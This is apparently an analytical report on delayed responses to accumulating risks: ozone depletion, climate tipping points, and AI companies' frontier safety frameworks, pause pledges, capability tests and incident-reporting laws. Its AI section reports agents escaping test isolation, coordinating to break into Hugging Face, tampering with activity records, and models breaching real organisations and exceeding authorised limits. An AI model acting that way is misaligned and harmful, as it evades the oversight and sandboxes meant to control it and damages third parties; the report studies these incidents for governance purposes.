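Suppose nature removes 1% of a gas from the air each year, while factories add an amount equal to 5% of what is already there. The stock grows by 4% a year. If the factories halve their emissions, it still grows by 1.5% a year. They have to cut emissions by 80% to keep the stock from growing. Even if they stop completely, the stock takes about 70 years to halve, so most of the response time comes after people have acted.

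### How the two gases differ

Most of the extra chlorine came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the world's ozone. Sunlight breaks them down there and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops. The two most common CFCs last about 50 and 100 years on average, so after factories stop making them, it takes decades for chlorine to decline and ozone to recover.

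Carbon dioxide has no single atmospheric lifetime. Oceans and plants absorb about half of each year's emissions, but part of the rest stays in the air for thousands of years. If the world reached net-zero emissions, with people removing as much carbon dioxide as they emitted, the oceans would keep absorbing the gas and its concentration would slowly fall. That alone would cool the planet, but the oceans also take centuries to warm fully, and this delayed warming would roughly cancel the cooling. The temperature would stay near its peak for centuries. The sea would keep rising as heat spread into deep water and ice sheets melted, so coastal cities would still have to plan new flood defences.

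Each year of delay therefore adds warming that lasts. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). CFCs disappear from the air on their own, but getting back to 1.5°C would require people to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, equal to eight years of emissions at the current rate, and store it permanently. UNEP is not sure that this can be done.

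### From the hypothesis to the treaty

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs will destroy ozone in the stratosphere |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, which promises cooperation and research but no cuts |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a large loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring |
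| September 1987 | The Montreal Protocol requires countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | Governments agree to phase out these CFCs completely by 2000 |
| 1992 | Richer countries bring their own deadline forward to 1996 |

Molina and Rowland had inferred the danger from chemistry, without a measured loss of ozone, and the chemical industry lobbied against regulation for a decade. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey then found that October ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, a much larger loss than anyone had predicted. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors and scientists were still checking them.

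The 1987 treaty alone would have halved the use of CFCs. As in the factory example, this would have slowed the growth of chlorine in the atmosphere without stopping it. The stock of chlorine fell because later agreements phased CFCs out.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, but the amount in the atmosphere has fallen much less. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these substances have declined over Antarctica by about a third since around 2000, relative to their levels before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

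Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full report of the next one is due at the end of 2026. Recovery may take longer than the 2022 estimate. The treaty exempts chemicals used as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to ten years, into the 2070s.

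The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of this trend because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. According to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered 25 million square kilometres on average at the height of the season. It was larger than the 2025 hole because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air cold. With as much chlorine as in 2000, it would have been some 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger still. Chlorine is a better indicator of the treaty's success because it is the stock itself. Anyone who looked only at the hole would have concluded that the treaty was working in 2025 and had failed a year later.

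Measuring the air also exposes cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. But the monitoring network has gaps, especially in the global South, and the treaty's members could not agree on how to run new stations there when they met in Kigali in November 2026. They did agree on $695 million for the fund that helps poorer countries comply, although nearly half was left over from earlier years.

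### Why governments agreed

Governments had been negotiating through UNEP since 1982, before the British discovery of the hole, although people often tell the story as a shock followed by a treaty. The treaty was signed 28 months after the discovery. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning because nobody yet knew what caused it. Two weeks after the signing, NASA announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The hole probably made ministers and voters more willing to listen, and it was later a powerful argument for tightening the treaty.

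Substitutes probably mattered more. Other gases already worked in spray cans, and DuPont, the largest CFC maker, said in 1986 that it could have replacements for other uses in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Some substitutes were therefore not ready when governments agreed to cut CFCs, and the expectation of new rules helped prompt companies to develop them. The few companies that made CFCs could also sell the replacements. American officials also estimated that cutting CFCs would save the United States far more than it cost, even if other countries did little.

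The treaty was easy to tighten. Its members have to review the cuts at least every four years in light of new science. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes enough of the main users can speed up the cuts for everyone, without new ratification. Governments therefore didn't have to decide in 1987 how deep the cuts would eventually be.

Climate policy has most of these advantages too. It has had its own UN forum since 1992, countries update their pledges every five years, and floods and heatwaves provide frequent shocks. But for most of that time it lacked a cheap substitute for coal, oil and gas, which are far more important to the economy than CFCs were. Two cases can't prove that cost was decisive, but the comparison suggests that a forum, a flexible treaty and a shock aren't enough without affordable alternatives.

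The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986 shows how quickly governments can act after a shock. Soviet officials kept quiet about it until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted two conventions, one on reporting accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts to draft them and the trust of both sides in the Cold War, and the Soviet Union was a member. The harm had plainly crossed borders, and nobody could dispute where it came from.

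Other accidents had less effect. Three Mile Island in 1979 released very little radiation and led to changes within the United States but no treaty. Fukushima in 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

Even the conventions adopted after Chernobyl only oblige governments to report an accident and cooperate in an emergency. They don't require anyone to make a reactor safer, and governments didn't adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994. After a shock, governments may therefore be quick to make easy promises but slow to make demanding ones, if they make them at all. This should temper hopes that an AI accident will prompt strong regulation.

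### Climate targets without triggers

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement sets no trigger for further action before warming reaches these limits. If a country misses its pledge, or the world passes 1.5°C, no one is automatically required to do more.

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Geo.tv's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). UNEP has concluded that overshooting 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C is now unavoidable. In its most favourable pathway, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require global emissions to fall from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Existing pledges, even if countries keep them all, would cut emissions by only 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by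 2035. Warming would reach about 2.6°C by 2100 under those pledges and about 2.8°C under current policies.

The temperature target would make a poor trigger because scientists judge it by averages over decades, as single years vary too much. If the planet warms by 0.2°C a decade, the average of the past twenty years is 0.2°C below the current level. By the time that average reached 1.5°C, actual warming would be about 1.7°C, and the carbon dioxide causing it would last for centuries.

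Emissions are a more useful indicator, but people can still misread them. The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will achieve seems to have narrowed in 2026. Mail & Guardian explains that this is largely because the United States, a large emitter, left the Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting its pledge.

Switzerland has shown that a climate trigger can work. Its law raised the tax on heating fuels automatically whenever emissions from those fuels missed an interim target. The tax rose in steps from 36 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2013 to 120 francs in 2022, the highest rate the law allowed. Parliament had approved the increases in advance, so ministers didn't have to defend each one. But in 2021 Swiss voters rejected a law that would have allowed a higher maximum, so even a successful trigger depends on public consent.

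### Misjudging a stock

Many people think a stock stops growing when the flow into it stops growing. In an experiment published in 2007, John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested this with about 200 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them trained in science, engineering or economics. The students read a short description of climate change and saw a graph in which carbon dioxide in the air rose gradually and then levelled off by 2100. They then sketched the emissions and removals that would produce this path.

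The task can be solved without climate science. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, like water in a bathtub, stops rising only when it is removed as fast as it is added, and at the time people were emitting it about twice as fast as nature was removing it. Yet 84% of the students drew paths that broke this rule. Nearly two thirds had the concentration levelling off while emissions stayed above removals. A common mistake was to draw emissions with the same shape as the concentration, rising and then flattening.

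Drawing graphs takes skill, so the sketches may overstate the confusion. In later experiments, many people made the same kind of mistake about shoppers entering and leaving a store, but others did better when researchers put the problem in words. Governments also have advisers who understand accumulation. The mistake matters mainly because voters who make it will expect that the world can wait for clear damage, then cut emissions and see the damage stop.

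The political scientist Moshe Maor offers a broader explanation of what he calls policy underreaction, a systematically slow or insufficient response to a growing risk, or no response at all. He looks at how policymakers estimate the risk and why an existing policy can persist when the risk has changed. A minister may misread the evidence, or read it correctly and still see no political gain in acting.

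Because ozone-depleting gases and carbon dioxide accumulate in the atmosphere, the damage people see today reflects past emissions and understates what is coming. The benefits of cutting emissions also arrive long after the minister responsible has left office. Voters may not reward prevention even when its benefits come sooner. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though the two researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

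Underreaction is easier to identify afterwards than at the time. A slow response could have been a sensible decision to wait for information, so critics have to show that the information available then already justified acting.

### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

Countries might cooperate better if they knew exactly where disaster began. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with 400 students in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each player had 20 chips and could contribute any number to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before choosing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

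When players know the threshold, cooperation makes sense for each of them, because someone who expects the others to contribute 135 chips can pay €6 for the last 15 and avoid losing €15. Most groups reached the threshold.

In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Above 100, each additional chip then reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 return, a player who pays €1 to contribute a chip gets €0.20 in benefit. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone does best if the players contribute all 200 chips, but each player does better by holding back. Contributions were much lower and disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which varied between €10 and €20 in a third version, made little difference.

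In a second study, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges for the threshold. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was small, but cooperation broke down once it became wider. A modest improvement in climate science may therefore do nothing for cooperation if the remaining uncertainty is too large. Unlike the students, governments have years to build trust and can punish each other through trade. But they also have more to gain by free riding, and some expect to suffer much less than others.

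### When the threshold may already be behind us

The players in these games learned immediately whether they had crossed the threshold, but with an ice sheet, the crossing may not show for decades. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models a planner who faces such a delay. The planner chooses how fast a stock grows or shrinks. If the stock ever exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay. The planner can see the catastrophe but not the trigger, so each time the stock reaches a new record level, the planner learns only later whether it crossed the threshold.

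Liski and Salanié call the probability that past experiments have already triggered a catastrophe the legacy of the past. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the threshold lay below the highest level reached, that the stock rose to that level all at once, and that the delay averages m years. If nothing has happened t years later, the legacy is

0.4e^(−t/m) / (0.6 + 0.4e^(−t/m)).

With an average delay of 50 years, the legacy is still 35% after ten quiet years, and it falls to 20% after fifty and 8% after a hundred. A quiet decade is therefore only slightly reassuring. If the stock keeps reaching new records during those quiet years, the legacy may rise instead of falling.

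The planner's best choice depends on whether a smaller stock would make the catastrophe less harmful. If it would make little difference, a high legacy is a reason to let the stock grow further, because the planner can at least enjoy the benefits until the catastrophe occurs. Liski and Salanié describe this as fatalism. In their carbon-budget example, if the legacy is above a critical level, the best policy is to keep emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

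A high legacy is a reason for early and deep cuts if a smaller stock would greatly reduce the harm. As years pass without a catastrophe, the planner grows more confident and lets the stock rise again. If the stock's earlier peak was already too high for further experiments to be worthwhile, the stock returns to that peak and goes no higher.

The carbon-budget version shows where the line falls. Let b be the benefit of emitting one more tonne, v the extra harm that tonne would do once the catastrophe came, a the chance each year that a triggered catastrophe arrives, and r the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future. Fatalism is the better policy when

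b > va/(a + r).

If the delay averages 50 years, a is 2%. If r is also 2%, future harm counts for half its value, so caution is worthwhile only if v is more than twice b. If the delay averages 200 years and r is unchanged, v must be more than five times b. The case for caution depends heavily on how much weight the planner gives to people who will live centuries from now.

On the cautious side of that line, suppose v is ten times b, the average delay is 50 years and the stock has already passed the level where experimenting should stop. The planner should then cut the stock if the legacy is above 20%, and otherwise hold it steady.

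Planners can learn by holding the stock steady while they wait, because each year without a catastrophe makes it less likely that the highest level reached so far was dangerous. If they keep emitting in the meantime, the stock reaches new highs whose effects won't be known for decades. For carbon dioxide, holding warming steady requires net-zero emissions, so waiting this way would be a drastic policy.

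The model leaves out some reasons for acting early. It assumes that once the stock has crossed the threshold, cutting it can't stop or slow the catastrophe. But an ice sheet might recover if the temperature fell back soon enough, which would make a quick response more valuable than it is in the model. The model also has a single planner, while in reality nearly 200 governments set climate policy and may free ride on each other.

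### Warning signs in the Atlantic

Scientists disagree about whether they could detect one of these thresholds, in the Atlantic overturning circulation, before the world crosses it. This circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Rain and melting ice make the northern water less salty and therefore lighter, so less of it sinks. A weaker circulation also brings less salt north, so beyond some point the weakening could continue by itself. A collapse would make northern Europe much colder and shift the rains that tropical farmers depend on.

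One proposed warning sign is that a system close to tipping recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Let c be the share of one year's deviation from normal that remains the next year. As the system approaches the tipping point, c rises towards 1 and the variance of the readings grows in proportion to 1/(1 − c²). If c goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples.

Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen applied this idea in 2023 to sea surface temperatures going back to 1870. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. They used temperature as a stand-in for the current because continuous direct measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with other plausible data and assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065.

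Two climate modelling studies published in 2025 left the dispute unsettled. In February, Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported that the circulation weakened but did not collapse completely in any of 34 models, even under extreme warming or a large influx of fresh water, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. In August, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues reported on model runs that extended past 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions.

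The two results conflict less than they seem to. Baker's team asked whether the whole circulation would stop, mostly within this century, while Drijfhout's team looked at its northern part over a longer period. The difference also matters for warning signs, because a signal might precede a partial collapse. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) addresses this possibility. Europe could still become much colder if only the northern part failed.

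*Predicting tipping points* (2026) continued the argument, and its subtitle refers to the "catch-22s of early-warning". One difficulty is that, with fifty yearly readings, an estimate of c near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 between one half-century and the next could easily be chance. A clear signal might therefore take longer to appear than governments have to respond.

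Drijfhout's team suggested that the circulation could pass its tipping point within the next few decades and take another 50 to 100 years to shut down. With this kind of delay, which Liski and Salanié describe, a trigger based on the circulation itself could come too late to prevent the collapse. A trigger based on emissions or temperature would come earlier, but nobody knows what level to choose.

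A weak signal can still justify preparing for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, because the burden of planning is small compared with the harm. In November 2025, Iceland's government classified a possible collapse as a national security risk, which led its ministries to start examining the effects on food, energy and transport.

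## Artificial intelligence: sudden harms and commitments to act before them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Several have published policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, for what they will do if they find such an ability. Unlike astronomers tracking an asteroid, these companies increase the danger they are measuring when they build better models, and they may lose money if they act on the results.

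### If-then commitments

Each framework is built on if-then commitments, which require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recounts Holden Karnofsky's argument that people can accept such commitments without agreeing on whether the danger is close. The test results are the indicator, the level of capability is the trigger, and the company is the actor. The limit is harder to specify, because nobody knows what test score corresponds to a real epidemic or a failed power grid.

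Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Its best-known trigger concerns models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against model theft and filters to block help with such weapons. Tests hadn't shown that the model had reached the trigger, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out. Under the cost-loss rule, that uncertainty can justify safeguards that cost little, and Anthropic (2026) describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable.

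Twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish frameworks. Twelve had done so by December 2025, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the other eight hadn't kept the promise.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Promising to stop work is harder than promising to add filters. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording about having to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this pledge.

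Anthropic says the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available, so even a firm answer would have applied to an older model.

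Anthropic also says it had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the political mood turned against regulation. It adds that the strictest safeguards are difficult to achieve. According to a RAND report, protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", so a company that promised such protection might have to stop for years.

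Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Suppose four companies are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. If one pauses, three quarters of the risk remains, and the total may even rise if its customers and researchers move to a more careless rival. This is a good reason to doubt that a lone pause would achieve much, but a weaker reason to drop the pledge in February, since Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. A public pause might also have persuaded governments that the danger was real.

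In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless. The policy director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and helped develop the original policy, worried that without yes-or-no thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no point at which anyone has to stop.

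The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It will follow the stricter industry list if it is confident that the other relevant companies are doing so too. This conditional promise could solve the problem of pausing alone, but only if companies can check on each other. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies' thresholds currently differ and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May. Each may have been an improvement, but a policy that the company can rewrite every month is a weak pre-commitment.

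### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses two levels of danger, High and Critical. In its 2025 framework, it said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it had to apply the Critical level for the first time, to a model called Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 August | After several days of tests, OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra |
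| 7 August | It publishes this conclusion and pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stronger controls |
| 18 August | It announces that it has paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 28 August | It restarts its largest planned training run, which it had also put on hold |
| 1 September | It names Astra its first Critical model |
| 3 September | It begins to release the model, as GPT-6 Astra, to selected organisations |

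OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching its first conclusion. It took 26 days to confirm that conclusion but tightened its controls before the confirmation was complete, much as bomber crews started their engines while officers checked a missile warning. Cybersecurity tests run on computers, so they produce results much sooner than laboratory trials in biology.

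The trigger led to stronger safeguards but not to a long halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a Critical model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Selected customers began receiving the model two days after that announcement. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. If the refusals hold, releasing it may have been reasonable, but OpenAI itself ran the tests, interpreted the framework and decided its safeguards were good enough.

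The trigger also comes late, because a company can test only a model it has already trained. A model could gain a dangerous ability in the middle of a training run, for example, a month before the company tests it. This delay matters little if the main danger is misuse by customers, who don't have the model yet, but it matters a great deal if someone could steal the model or if it could act harmfully inside the company.

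### When a test reaches its ceiling

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the time horizon, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, it was at least 16 hours.

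METR can't say how far a model's time horizon exceeds 16 hours, because its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above that length. A model that completes nearly every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and the results would look much the same. If a government had set a trigger at 40 hours, a normal working week, METR couldn't say whether such a model had reached it.

Harder tests take time to make. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will go from 16 to 40 hours in a little over five months and reach 160 hours, about a month of work, in just over thirteen months. To measure a horizon that long, METR would need people to complete tasks of that length for comparison. Fifty tasks with three people on each would take 24,000 hours, or about thirteen years of one person's work. Many people can work at once, but someone has to design the tasks and find and pay the experts,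 ideally well before the old test stops working.

A framework can prepare for this by treating the ceiling as a trigger. The company would agree in advance that once a test can no longer rule out the dangerous level, it will act as if the model has reached that level until better evidence shows otherwise. Anthropic did roughly this with its biology safeguards in 2025. The rule has a larger downside when the required action is a pause, since a poor test could then stop a harmless project for months.

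### How long the responses took in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human help, were taking cybersecurity tests in which they were supposed to work in isolation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 of them took part.

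The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The attack had been over for a week by then, so no decision triggered by that finding could have stopped it. Only protection that was already working, such as better isolation or monitoring that cut off the agents automatically, could have done so.

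Other cases took much longer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The first test was in April, at least 91 days earlier. In a case involving Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people, 84 days passed between the access and the notice to the government. These totals don't show how much of the time was spent noticing the problem and how much was spent deciding to report it. A company can shorten the time spent deciding by agreeing on a rule for when to report.

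The Critical threshold would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classed any earlier model as Critical. The agents did damage because there were many of them and the barriers around them failed. A capability threshold applied to one model at a time can easily miss that combination, so companies also need triggers based on what agents do, such as any contact with a system outside the test.

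Incidents did lead to pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards during training. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

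These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop alone. But they were short, and several came after an agent had escaped. The shelved release is more encouraging because a test led OpenAI to act before customers had the model.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show compliance, gives the deadlines for these reports.

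| Event | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if it amounts to a catastrophe under the law | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, if theft of or tampering with a model leads to death or injury | 5 days |
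| Death | 15 days, if it results from such a breach, loss of control or a catastrophe | 10 days |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | 15 days, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | No separate deadline |

The Californian law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that hurts nobody would therefore meet the European triggers more easily. California's rule on deception covers something the Code doesn't single out, and it could apply to the Hugging Face case because the agents tried to tamper with records of their actions. But someone would first have to judge whether this showed a "materially" greater risk. The WHO's always-notify list avoids that kind of judgement by naming diseases. A similar list for AI might include any agent that leaves its test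 environment.

Both systems count the deadline from when the company learns of the incident. If the Hugging Face attack counted under both, and OpenAI found out on 20 July, the European report would have been due on 25 July and the Californian one on 4 August, 14 and 24 days after the attack began. Reports this late can still warn other companies and help governments prevent a repeat. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, but it can't speed up detection either.

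The AI Act has another reporting rule, Article 73, for systems used in high-risk settings such as hiring. Mengesha and colleagues say it applies from 2 August 2026. However, the EU had just postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the rule may have little effect until then.

An incident report is useful only if the government that receives it can act on it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

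### Capability growth and the time it takes to make law

Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires audits of AI developers from 2028. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months, from 16 hours, for example, to about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. Growth would be about 70-fold if the doubling time were 89 days, which METR measured in January 2026 for the period since 2024. It would be about 6-fold if the doubling time were seven months, close to the longer trend since 2019.

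Auditors in Illinois would therefore examine systems very different from those lawmakers had in mind. Lawmakers can allow for this by requiring audits of the most capable models at the time, and by letting a regulator update the tests without a new law. A shorter delay would also help. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow by only about 70% in that time.

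A 23-fold increase in task length doesn't imply a 23-fold increase in danger. Task length measures the well-defined work a model can complete half the time, and a criminal plan with a 50% chance of failure at each of five steps would succeed only about once in 32 attempts. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what it has access to and how good the defences are. A less capable model that controls a power station could do more damage than a more capable one on an isolated computer. Defenders can also use better models, for example to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

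Improvements in AI may also have no effect for a long time, then a large one. If making a certain weapon takes twelve difficult steps and a model can help with eleven, one more improvement could matter more than all the earlier ones. The formula for doubling harms therefore can't be applied directly to task length, because nobody knows the limit in hours. The comparison still shows how quickly evidence about AI goes out of date.

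### If AI speeds up its own development

The doubling time itself might fall. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen if AI systems took over most AI research. Better systems would do more research, and do it faster, which would produce still better systems. This cycle wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories, because software improvements can be used almost immediately.

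Whether progress would accelerate depends partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Researchers summarise this with a number, r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and slows down if r is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's rate within about a year and a half.

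Several things could slow or prevent this. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, useful data may run short, and a large training run can take three months regardless of its designers' skill. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, and the estimates of r come from limited data and simplified models. They still think the possibility is serious enough to prepare for, because governments would have little time to make new laws once it began.

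To see how acceleration would affect a trigger, suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. In 18 months there would be about ten doublings instead of four and a half, and growth would be about 1,300-fold instead of 23-fold. A response planned around today's doubling time would come far too late. No real process could accelerate like this forever, but it wouldn't have to continue for long to make the response late.

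Governments could track how much AI research AI systems do themselves. Anthropic reports that its models did 1% of its research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and existing laws don't require companies to report such figures in a standard form. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring standard reports and perhaps placing independent auditors inside the companies. Anthropic's trigger for automated research is a model that could make two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. An outside auditor would have trouble checking whether a model met that threshold without access to the company's records.

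### Whether a catastrophe could come within days

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, doubts that greater intelligence alone could lead to a sudden catastrophe. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists the conditions for a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. Someone must first create a superintelligent system. The system must have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, then quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous. The control and knowledge must be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the system or its user must use them to cause harm.

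If five such conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. But the conditions aren't independent, because a system clever enough to meet the first is also more likely to meet the others. Multiplying separate estimates can therefore understate the danger.

Luuk's stronger argument is that experiments take time. Suppose a system picks a useful idea with probability s, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a share u of the ideas work. Its chance of success on each test is

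s + (1 − s)u.

If a tenth of the ideas work, a system with s = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with s = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is nearly five times as fast. But if a weapon requires 100 successful experiments in sequence, and each experiment takes a month, even the better system needs about nine years.

The argument is persuasive for a system that has to invent new physical technology alone. It is weaker if the system can run thousands of experiments at once or persuade many laboratories to help. It also gives little reassurance where experiments take seconds, and Luuk acknowledges that purely digital harms are the main exception. In his simulations, the best possible system needed about 900 units of time in the physical setting but about nine in the digital one. The Hugging Face attack was a digital harm that lasted three days and required no superintelligence.

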